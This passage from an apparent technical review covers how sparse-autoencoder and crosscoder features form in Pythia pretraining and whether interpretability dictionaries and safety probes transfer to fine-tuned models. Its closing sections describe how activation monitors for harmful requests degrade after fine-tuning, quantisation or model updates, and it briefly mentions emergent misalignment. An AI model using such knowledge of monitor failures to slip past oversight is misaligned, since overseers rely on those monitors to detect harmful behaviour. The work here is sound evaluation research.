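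### Single words before concepts

Xu and colleagues applied SAE-Track mainly to layer 4 of Pythia-410M. They distinguish token-level latents, which fire mostly on one token such as "century", from concept-level latents, which fire on related tokens such as "authentication" and "getRole()". Token-level latents already existed at random initialization. Concept-level latents formed gradually, some from latents that had fired without a clear pattern and others from token-level latents.

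To measure this, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activated a latent most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then went back and compared the model's activations on those inputs at each earlier checkpoint $t$:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{top inputs of latent } i) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{random inputs}).$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations. It was high from the beginning for token-level latents, but for concept-level latents it started low, rose smoothly and levelled off. The shared index can't have produced this rise, because the similarities come from the model's own activations. But because the inputs were chosen at the final checkpoint, the method misses any feature that the model formed and later lost.

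The decoder directions kept moving after the latents had reached their final meaning and settled only late in training. If that movement comes from the model, a description of what a latent fires on could stay accurate for much of pretraining while a probe along its direction became outdated.

### A turn around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, using one middle layer of Pythia-160M and one of Pythia-6.9B. They measured a latent's strength at each checkpoint by the length of its decoder vector. To check this measure, they trained probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict whether a latent was firing. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder lengths, so a longer vector usually meant that the feature was easier to read from the activations.

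Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present at random initialization, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of these lasted for nearly all the rest of training. They were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, close to the maximum of 66% for latents that form around step 1,000, since 11 checkpoints come before that step.

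Ge and colleagues also report that directions from before step 1,000 were almost at right angles to those from after it. The directions then rotated more slowly, and the final ones still resembled those from just after step 1,000. But the statistic covers latents that emerge during training, and a latent's decoder vector has almost no length before the latent emerges. The right angle may therefore mean that the feature had no direction yet, rather than that the model turned an existing one. The slower rotation afterwards is better evidence of drift.

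Before the turn, the model mostly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Its predictions quickly approached those frequencies, and its loss approached the lowest value that the frequencies alone allow. Ge and colleagues call this a statistical learning phase and the period after it a feature learning phase. They found the same transition with two other seeds of Pythia-160M and with a GPT-2 model, and it remained when they trained the crosscoder on different text or on half as many checkpoints.

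They then applied the capacity formula from the toy models to the decoder vectors and summed the results. The total fell and then rose again around the turn, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. They suggest that the model compressed its early features to make room for new ones, as we would expect if features competed for capacity. But the total mainly shows how evenly the vectors spread over the dimensions. This crosscoder has 98,304 latents, and if that many vectors of equal length pointed in random directions, the total would be about 99%, even though every vector would overlap with thousands of others. The fading of the early latents is consistent with competition, but it would also happen if they were no longer useful for the model's predictions.

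More complex latents tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 latents that a language model had rated for complexity. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which fire when a sequence starts to repeat and help predict how it continues, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

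Ge and colleagues estimated how much each latent contributed to choosing the right verb after openings such as "The teachers near the desk". Removing a few tens of the top latents disrupted the choice, and keeping only those latents restored it. Latents for plural nouns formed before those that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb. Three of the phrase latents were each the largest contributor at different points in training. A latent's label can therefore stay accurate while another latent overtakes it in importance. On a harder task, working out which of two people receives an object, removing the top latents hurt performance, but keeping only those latents did not restore it.

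### From word endings to grammatical classes

Decoder length shows how strongly a latent is present, which isn't the same as how much the model uses it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore followed the latents' effects on grammar. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on sets of two or three checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. The main Pythia set contains the checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. For each latent they estimated the effect $E_c$ that removing it would have on verb agreement at checkpoint $c$, and divided the effects into shares:

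$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{c'} |E_{c'}|} .$$

A latent that responds to the word ending "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it mattered most at the earliest checkpoint. A latent for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. In general, latents for particular tokens gave way to latents for grammatical classes. This shift continued between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy on the task had already levelled off.

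In the multilingual model BLOOM, many latents early in pretraining were specific to one language. By the end, the languages shared more of their most important latents, especially those written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and many of the latents Hindi shared with other languages were related to punctuation.

The Pythia results overlap with those of Ge and colleagues more than one would expect given their different methods. If 143,000 steps cover 286 billion tokens, the 1-billion checkpoint falls near step 500 and the 4-billion checkpoint near step 2,000. These checkpoints are on either side of the turn at step 1,000, so much of the difference between them probably comes from that one transition. The changes after 4 billion tokens are more informative about whether an interpretation lasts.

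Bayazit and colleagues also tested their measure, RelIE, by removing the ten most important latents for each task one at a time. On one of the agreement tasks, between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, RelIE had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the measured effects of removal, compared with 0.32 for decoder length. The gap was usually smaller, and in a few comparisons decoder length did slightly better.

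RelIE ignores the sign of an effect, so a latent that went from helping the model to hindering it could appear to have kept its role. The crosscoder is also least complete at the last checkpoint, when the model is most capable. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at the first Pythia checkpoint, 0.16 at the second and 0.54 at the last.

### The output layer develops too

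Any measurement of how a latent affects the model's answer passes through the model's last matrix, called the unembedding or readout. It has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the token's score is the dot product of that row with the final hidden state $h$. If a later checkpoint has the hidden state $h'$ and the row $w'_v$, the score has changed by

$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v) .$$

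A better answer can therefore come from a change in the hidden state, the readout, or both. He and colleagues separated the two by training probes on the hidden states and by decoding one checkpoint's hidden states with another's readout. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe identified almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model itself chose the correct verb no more often than chance. None of the readouts from other intermediate checkpoints did better.

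In all three Pythia models they studied, their crosscoder on the readout's rows showed the largest reorganisation between steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In Pythia-160M, all 35 word categories they tested, such as nouns for animals, had become readable from the rows by step 1,000. In OLMo-2-7B, the reorganisation peaked 1% to 3% of the way through the main training phase, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

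This period includes much of the shift that Ge and colleagues describe. A latent that first affects the choice of verb around step 1,000 may be new, or the readout may have only just started to use it.

He and colleagues also showed that the readout's timing can change independently. They trained four models with 31 million parameters, three of which differed only in the readout's learning rate. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the step at which the readout's latents peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. The gap between the probe and the model's output also closed sooner, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats (the usual unit of prediction loss). They trained only one model per setting, and the readout makes up 42% of the parameters in a model this small, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Even so, when a feature starts to matter can depend on how fast a different part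 of the network learns.

### About fifty latents that persist

Stecher and colleagues make the strongest claim about early training. They argue that the first 1% of training largely fixes a small group of latents, and that the rest of the model's representations then organise around those latents.

They trained TopK SAEs on four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They considered a latent alive if it fired on at least 0.5% of 20,000 test tokens. They matched latents one to one between neighbouring checkpoints, and accepted a match if the correlation between their firing patterns was at least 0.5. They call a latent a persistent carrier if its chain of matches covers at least four of the six checkpoints after the random start. Pythia-160M had 51 carriers and Pythia-410M had 49.

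By step 1,000, 73% of the carriers in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present, though the smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end. The carriers' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final ones, but their decoder directions were nearly unrelated to the final directions and kept approaching them for the rest of training. Stecher and colleagues suggest that latents which fire in many contexts survive because they receive gradients more often, and that later training adjusts the survivors' directions.

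They also arranged the latents in a hierarchy, with broad latents above narrower ones that fire on many of the same tokens. By the end, 64% of living latents in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one were in the part of the hierarchy headed by the carriers. The hierarchy describes overlap in firing and doesn't show that one latent led another to form.

Removing latents one at a time showed no difference between levels of the hierarchy, so Stecher and colleagues removed whole groups across all four layers at once. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

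| Latents removed together | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Latents high in the hierarchy that did not persist | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Latents at the bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

### What the ablations can support

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for persistent and non-persistent latents overlap between 0.51 and 0.90, so the difference could be due to chance, though it may be real. A passage-by-passage comparison of the two groups on the same test text would test this more precisely. Stecher and colleagues say the carriers' load is about 91 times that of the latents at the bottom, but this ratio means little because the bottom latents' load is indistinguishable from zero.

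The result for Pythia-410M is much clearer and is the best evidence that persistence correlates with importance. But in this model, the latents at the bottom mattered more than the non-persistent ones near the top, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the upper levels matter most. Stecher and colleagues matched the non-persistent group to the carriers by number, layer and level, but not by how often the latents fire, so the carriers may matter more simply because they are active on more tokens.

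The result in Pythia-160M is also unexpected, because only the carriers with poor labels had a measurable joint effect on the loss. A language model gave labels with high or medium confidence to 32 of the 51 carriers, such as latents for word endings or for openings like "Although" and "Despite". These 32 appeared early and persisted, but removing them together raised the loss by 0.001 nats, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.17. The other 19 have poor labels and fire on things like corrupted characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing them raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with an interval from 0.06 to 2.55. The width of that interval suggests that a few of the 32 test passages account for most of the effect.

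Some of the evidence for early formation follows from the definitions. A carrier has to cover four of the six checkpoints, which means appearing by step 40,000, so a latent that forms later can't count, however important it becomes. Stecher and colleagues report that stricter definitions strengthen the result, since every latent present at all six checkpoints had appeared by step 1,000. But step 1,000 is the first checkpoint, so any latent present at all six must have appeared by then.

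The finding that firing patterns settle before directions has a similar problem, because the matching keeps only latents whose firing patterns stay similar, regardless of their directions. A feature with a stable direction and a changing firing pattern would drop out of the sample. SAE-Track gives some independent support, because it links latents without requiring their firing patterns to match, and it also found directions moving after the meanings had settled. The crosscoder of Ge and colleagues can't test which settles first, because it gives each latent one underlying activation for all checkpoints.

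Stecher and colleagues tried to isolate the role of direction by replacing the carriers' final decoder directions with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than removing the carriers did. The result shows that the old directions are of no use to the finished model. It is weak evidence on whether direction matters more than firing, because an unrelated direction should do at least as much harm as removal. If a latent contributes a vector of length 1, removing it leaves an error of length 1, while replacing it with a perpendicular vector of the same length leaves an error of $\sqrt2$.

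The SAEs are another source of doubt. Each one trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 64, or about 256,000 activations. That is about a twentieth of the data in the shortest runs of Ghosh and colleagues, and even those dictionaries matched a well-trained reference poorly. Song and colleagues also showed that a latent that fires often is easier to find again in a new dictionary, so broad latents would seem to persist longer even if the model kept every feature equally well. Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other seeds and found that the number of carriers changed by at most 12%, but the carriers could still be different latents each time.

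Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. Stecher and colleagues report that in Pythia-160M, 43% of the latents in the broadest quarter at step 1,000 survived to the end. Since 3,198 latents were alive at that step, about 340 in that quarter should have survived, but they count only 37 latents present at all six checkpoints. They also predicted the future carriers from firing statistics at step 1,000. The classifier ranked a future carrier above another latent 80% of the time, but only 4 of its top 37 candidates were carriers. This hit rate is about nine times better than chance but still far too low for choosing which latents to study.

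The same paper also provides the strongest evidence against an early, fixed structure. In the last measured layer of Pythia-160M, the number of living latents fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. None of the carriers is in this layer. Training the SAE on ten times as much data left almost the same number alive. Statistics that don't depend on an SAE also changed. The largest activation fell to a seventh of its earlier value, and the activations varied along far fewer directions. Most labels on that layer's latents would have stopped applying more than halfway through training, and the change would not have been visible in the model's loss, which kept falling smoothly.

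### Neurons left over from early training

Studies of image classifiers give another reason not to equate early formation with importance. These networks often contain class-selective neurons, which respond much more to one class of image than to others. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured selectivity as

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}} ,$$

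where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on dalmatians and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier built from four successive modules, for 90 epochs (passes through the ImageNet photographs). Selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch. Within a few epochs it fell in the first three modules, though not to zero, and stayed high in the last.

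In the first three modules, removing the most selective neurons always did less damage than removing random ones. Removing selective neurons did the most damage in the early epochs, although this trend was weaker in the second module. Ranadive and colleagues then added a penalty on selectivity in these three modules. The penalty lowered the network's accuracy when it was applied from the start, but made little difference when it began after the first epoch or later. They conclude that the network needs selective neurons at the very beginning and that those found later are a remnant of that stage. The penalty might also have disturbed early learning more generally, since strongly increasing selectivity in the first few epochs harmed training too.

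Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* to argue that researchers should study how models develop as well as the finished product. Selective neurons had looked like good candidates for interpretation because each seemed to have one clear meaning, but Biderman and colleagues call them a "vestigial remnant of early training". That description is a little too broad, because selective neurons in the last module remained important throughout training, and removing them did more damage than removing random ones. Ranadive and colleagues also averaged selectivity across each module rather than following individual neurons, so the selective neurons in the finished network may not be the ones that were selective in the first epoch.

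Image classifiers may differ from language models here, but the 32 well-labelled carriers in Pythia-160M fit the same pattern. A unit that appears early and persists isn't necessarily important. About a third of the carriers were already weakly active at step 0, and Biderman and colleagues point out that SAEs can give plausible interpretations even of untrained networks. So some persistent latents may reflect regularities in the text that a random network passes on, whether or not the trained model uses them.

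### A prediction about fine-tuning

Stecher and colleagues predict, but do not test, that fine-tuning will rotate the carriers' decoder directions without changing what the carriers fire on. If so, descriptions of when these latents fire would stay valid after fine-tuning, but probes and steering vectors would need refitting.

Their matching method would be a poor test because it would discard any latent whose firing pattern changed, leaving only the stable ones. A fairer test would start from a fixed list of latents in the original model and treat every unmatched latent as evidence against the prediction, after correcting for the usual differences between seeds. For properties with labelled examples, such as grammatical number, researchers could compare probes fitted before and after fine-tuning instead of using dictionaries.

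## Dictionaries and probes applied to fine-tuned models

Fitting new interpretation tools to every version of a model takes time and computing power, so researchers often reuse the old ones. They usually fit a dictionary or a probe to a base model, which has only been pretrained, and then apply it to the chat model fine-tuned from that base. Whether this works depends on what they use the tool for. A dictionary can reconstruct the chat model's activations well using latents that no longer match their labels, and a probe can rank inputs correctly while its old threshold produces far too many false positives.

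### Dictionaries on chat models

In 2024, researchers trained dictionaries on a middle layer of several base models and applied them to the matching chat models. They replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{dictionary}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}} .$$

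Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the prediction loss when the layer's activations are all set to zero. Tsatsos (2026) recounts in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that the dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B recovered 98.85% of the chat model's loss, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model.

These percentages make both dictionaries look better than they are, because zeroing a whole layer damages the model so badly. The chat model's loss was 1.70 nats when intact and 10.37 with the layer zeroed, so the base dictionary's 98.85% recovery still adds about 0.10 nats. The chat model's own dictionary adds about 0.09. The small gap between these increases is better evidence of transfer than either percentage, although the base dictionary needed more active latents.

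The evaluation also excluded activations with unusually large norms, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the first token of a text. Dictionaries trained on one model reconstructed these activations badly in the other, and the errors spread to later computations. On Gemma v1 2B, transfer failed even with the outliers excluded. This was probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's weights unusually far, but one case isn't enough to determine how much the weights can change before transfer fails.

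Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a larger test on six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active at a time, at three depths of each base model. They first switched the base model's input from web text to chat transcripts, which raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. They then replaced the base model with the chat model, which raised it by another 2% to 3%, for a total increase of 7% to 8%.

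So most of the increase in reconstruction error came from unfamiliar text. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries hardly got worse, and Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which fits the same explanation. However, their comparison left out the chat models on web text, and the share of the error due to text might be different if they had changed the model before the text.

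### Good reconstruction with the wrong labels

A dictionary's reconstruction error can stay the same after fine-tuning even when a latent's label no longer fits, because the error depends on the sum of all the active latents and a label describes only one. Suppose a dictionary has a "plural" latent with direction $(1, 0)$ and a "French" latent with direction $(0, 1)$, and fine-tuning rotates the model's plural feature from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$. The dictionary can still reconstruct the feature with zero error by activating the first latent at 0.8 and the second at 0.6, but the "French" latent now fires on English plurals.

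Conversely, reconstruction can get worse while every latent keeps firing on the same inputs. This happens if fine-tuning adds a constant vector to every activation, in a direction that doesn't affect the encoder's output.

Galichin and colleagues therefore also compared which latents fired in each base model and its chat model. They ran both models on the same web text and selected the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active latents, these ratios would correspond to between 18 and 67 shared latents.

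Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly keeps the base model's features and changes when they fire. Their measurements support the narrower claim that a researcher can't rely on the base model's labels for these tokens. Rotation could also explain the low overlap, as with Chopra's frozen SAE. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 differ by 45% of their length, and the paper doesn't report how many latents two activations this far apart share within a single model. The overlap may also be much higher on the remaining tokens, where the activations hardly changed.

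Their other measurement divides the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, which they take as evidence that the dictionary captures patterns specific to the chat model. But if the two activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance is 20% of the squared length, so a dictionary that misses 14% of each activation's squared length would score 0.7. A score below 1 is therefore evidence of little more than reasonably good reconstruction.

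In a study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked latents by how much more they fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 latents appeared in both lists, so most "harmful request" latents picked out in the base model would be the wrong ones to monitor after fine-tuning. The best combination of latents from the chat model's list had a cosine of 0.51 with the direction that separates the two kinds of request in the chat model, compared with 0.34 for the base model's list.

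Some of this difference may come from the prompt format. The chat prompts ended with a template marker that cues the model to reply, and the base prompts ended with a line break. Since the latents were read at the final position, the two lists could differ even if the model had not changed.

A popular way to find out what fine-tuning did is to look for base latents that have become more active. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried this on Gemma-2-2B in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* and got latents they could not interpret. They suggest several reasons, including interference from template markers and a dictionary that was too small. They also note that OpenAI researchers had used the approach successfully to detect emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Whether the approach works seems to depend on the dictionary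 and the kind of fine-tuning.

### What frozen dictionaries show about fine-tuning

Two studies from 2026 used frozen dictionaries to examine what supervised fine-tuning changes. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on logical reasoning, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The latents changed more in later layers. After fine-tuning on reasoning, their cosine similarity with their original values was 0.874 in layer 7 and 0.557 in layer 22. More than half of the fall in layer 22 occurred during the first 400 of the 2,000 training examples, so even short fine-tuning can change a dictionary's readings.

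To find which latents were involved, Chopra calculated the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original activations along these directions, and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted these latents by their published descriptions. In layer 22, 40% of those that switched for the reasoning task and 25% for mathematics were latents for computer code, though neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to its objective.

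That may be true, but these counts are weak evidence for it, because the 40% is 4 latents out of 10 and the 25% is 5 out of 20. Chopra doesn't report how many of the dictionary's latents concern code in general, or what a random push of the same size would do. The dictionary's size also affects the result. For the tool-calling task in layer 22, 42.5% of the switched latents in a dictionary of 16,000 had no clear connection to any skill of an assistant, compared with 12% in a dictionary of 262,000, even though the language model's changes were the same in both cases.

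Chopra also argues that safety training is unusual because it disturbs early layers most, with 30 switched latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method takes the top ten latents for each direction that stands out, so these totals only mean that three directions stood out in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The latents' overall similarity after safety training was 0.898 in layer 7 and 0.707 in layer 22, so by this measure the later layer changed more, as it did for the other tasks.

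*SAE as a Crystal Ball* tries to predict the changes before fine-tuning. Its main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems. The 100 latents that changed most, out of 28,672 in the dictionary, accounted for 25% of the total change, so the change was concentrated, but most of it was still in the other latents.

To predict which latents would change, the researchers put worked solutions into the original model's prompt and recorded which latents responded most. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning, while fewer than one would be expected by chance. The researchers then measured how strongly the predicted latents respond to material from other subjects. The strength of the response correlated at more than 0.7 with the change in the model's accuracy in each subject. Accuracy fell by 9.8% in engineering and by 0.2% in law. The correlation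 is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers tested the subjects with the largest and smallest changes.

The method predicted little when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, instead of supervised fine-tuning, which shows it examples. The predicted latents overlapped less with the ones that actually changed. When the researchers used the latents that had changed instead of the predicted ones, the correlation was strong again.

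The study assumes that each latent stands for the same concept before and after fine-tuning. Its interpretation of the changes depends on this assumption, but its predictions don't, because they use only the original model's activations. Setting the most changed latents to zero reduced mathematical ability, while zeroing random latents did not, and the researchers take this to mean that fine-tuning had altered latents for mathematics. But the latents that change most on mathematical text are likely to be those active on it, so random latents are a weak comparison. Latents that are equally active on mathematics but changed little would be a better comparison.

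### Latents that only look new

A frozen dictionary has no latents for features that the chat model acquired during fine-tuning. Crosscoders seem to solve this problem, since they learn their latents from both models, but they can make a feature that was already in the base model look new. A latent appears to be chat-only when its decoder vector has almost no length in the base model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and found 3,176 such latents, most of which were in fact present in the base model.

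The mistake comes from the usual sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_j z_j \big( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \big),$$

which can go wrong in two ways. Minder and colleagues call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the chat model and length $a$ in the base model, and the latent's activation is 1. Giving it a base decoder vector of length $b$ leaves a squared error of $(a-b)^2$ and costs $\lambda b$ in penalty. The best length is $b = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of length 0.2 disappears from the base model completely, while its vector in the chat model only shrinks from 1 to 0.8.

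The other problem, latent decoupling, can affect a feature that is identical in both models. A single shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 adds $2\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty whenever it fires with strength 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together add $\lambda$ each and reconstruct both models equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind, with decoder vectors that pointed in the same direction.

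They detect both problems with a test called Latent Scaling. For each chat-only latent $j$, the test finds the multiple of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta\, z_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The ratio of this fitted value to the corresponding value for the chat model is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both models. Repeating the fit on parts of the base activation shows why a latent wrongly appeared specific to the chat model. If the latent fits the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the penalty has shrunk its base vector to near zero. If it fits the part that the crosscoder did reconstruct, other latents already represent the feature in the base model.

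The correction is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. A weak base vector then adds nothing to the training loss, and a decoupled pair takes up two of the limited places when one latent would do. Chat-only latents in the new crosscoder showed almost no sign of either problem, and they affected the output as their label implies. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The half of the latents with the largest difference in decoder length closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, decoder length did not indicate which latents mattered.

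Many of the new latents have clear meanings. One fires when the user states something false and another when the user asks about the model's own feelings. About 40% fire mainly on the template markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

Even the corrected crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire on different inputs. Suppose a feature fires on 100 inputs in both models, and on another 50 in the chat model only. A shared latent can cover the first 100, and the crosscoder may add a chat-only latent with the same direction for the other 50. Latent Scaling will classify this latent as specific to the chat model, because the base activations on those 50 inputs don't contain the direction. If Galichin and colleagues are right that fine-tuning mainly reuses old features, this should happen often. Checking whether each chat-only latent points the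 same way as some shared latent would catch the simplest cases.

Crosscoders also tend to learn shared latents, because a single shared latent helps reconstruct both models' activations. They can therefore miss smaller differences between the models. Dumas and colleagues got better results from an ordinary SAE trained on the chat activation minus the base activation. Its reconstruction of the difference recovered 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

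### Probes across a change of model

Probes are easier to check than dictionaries, because the researcher has labelled examples and can test the old probe directly on the new model, whereas nobody knows the right answer for most dictionary latents. Tsatsos ran this test on probes that separate safe from unsafe requests. The probes were trained on four base models using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

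Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. The distillation consisted of training the base model on about 800,000 samples produced with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The table gives AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. It also gives rotation, the angle between the safety directions of the base model and its successor. A model's safety direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

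| Successor | Rotation | Base probe on the base model | Base probe on the successor | New probe on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
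| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The directions rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models. The amount of rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. Of the two rotations of about 17°, one came with the largest gain and the other with a gain of only 0.007. With 450 prompts the estimates are uncertain, and Tsatsos doesn't rule out AUC losses of a few hundredths.

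This is partly because AUC falls only slightly when the separation between the two classes shrinks moderately. By the cosine rule for a fixed reader, a rotation of 30° leaves 87% of that separation. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, this lowers an AUC of 0.93 only to 0.90. The classes were also slightly easier to separate in the successors than in the base models, as the last column shows, which made up for some of the loss.

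The distilled models kept 88% to 98% of their separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts from the angle. This can happen because a probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along the probe's weight vector, which needn't point along the safety direction. For example, suppose that the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe prompts changes from $(1, 0.5, 0)$ to $(1, 0, 0.5)$. It has rotated by 37°, but a probe that uses only the first coordinate still measures a difference of 1. Tsatsos suggests that some of the measured rotation is harmless in this way. The evidence is thin, since it comes from four distilled models and the chat models show no consistent pattern.

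The rotation doesn't seem to have much to do with safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions in the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than average. Most of them rotated by similar amounts under distillation. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in all four families.

On XSTest, the probes did much better than a classifier that uses only the prompt's text (AUC 0.728). On a second benchmark, OR-Bench, their advantage over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, they also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. The probes therefore respond partly to alarming wording, and "harmful request" was an inaccurate label for them even in the base model. Their successful transfer shows partly that a representation of how a request sounds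 survives fine-tuning, which is less surprising than if a representation of harm survived.

These results don't extend to reinforcement learning. Tsatsos also looked at checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone, but the activations had barely changed. Their cosine similarity with the base model's activations was at least 0.9998, so almost any probe would still have worked.

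### Updates that break a probe

Failures were much more common in other experiments. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on two chat models, at six layers each, and froze the probes. Duan then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, or quantised them, storing the weights at lower precision. The probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the type of LoRA, and in 1% to 3% of cases after quantisation.

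The results depended heavily on which property the probe read. Across all the updates, probes for personal information lost that much in 57% of cases and probes for harmful requests in 36%, but probes trained on XSTest in only 8%. This may partly explain why Duan's results differ from those of Tsatsos, who used XSTest. Duan suggests that information as specific as a phone number may lie along directions in which activations vary little, so training displaces it more easily. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to rewrite text containing personal information, which probably changed what the probes for it were reading.

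*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes for XSTest became unreliable in Qwen2.5 models after a small amount of training to refuse harmful requests, while quantisation had little effect. The experiments in this section also differ in their starting models, prompt formats and the tokens they read, and nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is too early to say which combinations are reliable.

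A probe can fail in use even if its AUC is unchanged, because a monitor also needs a threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that a probe would flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly released update. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

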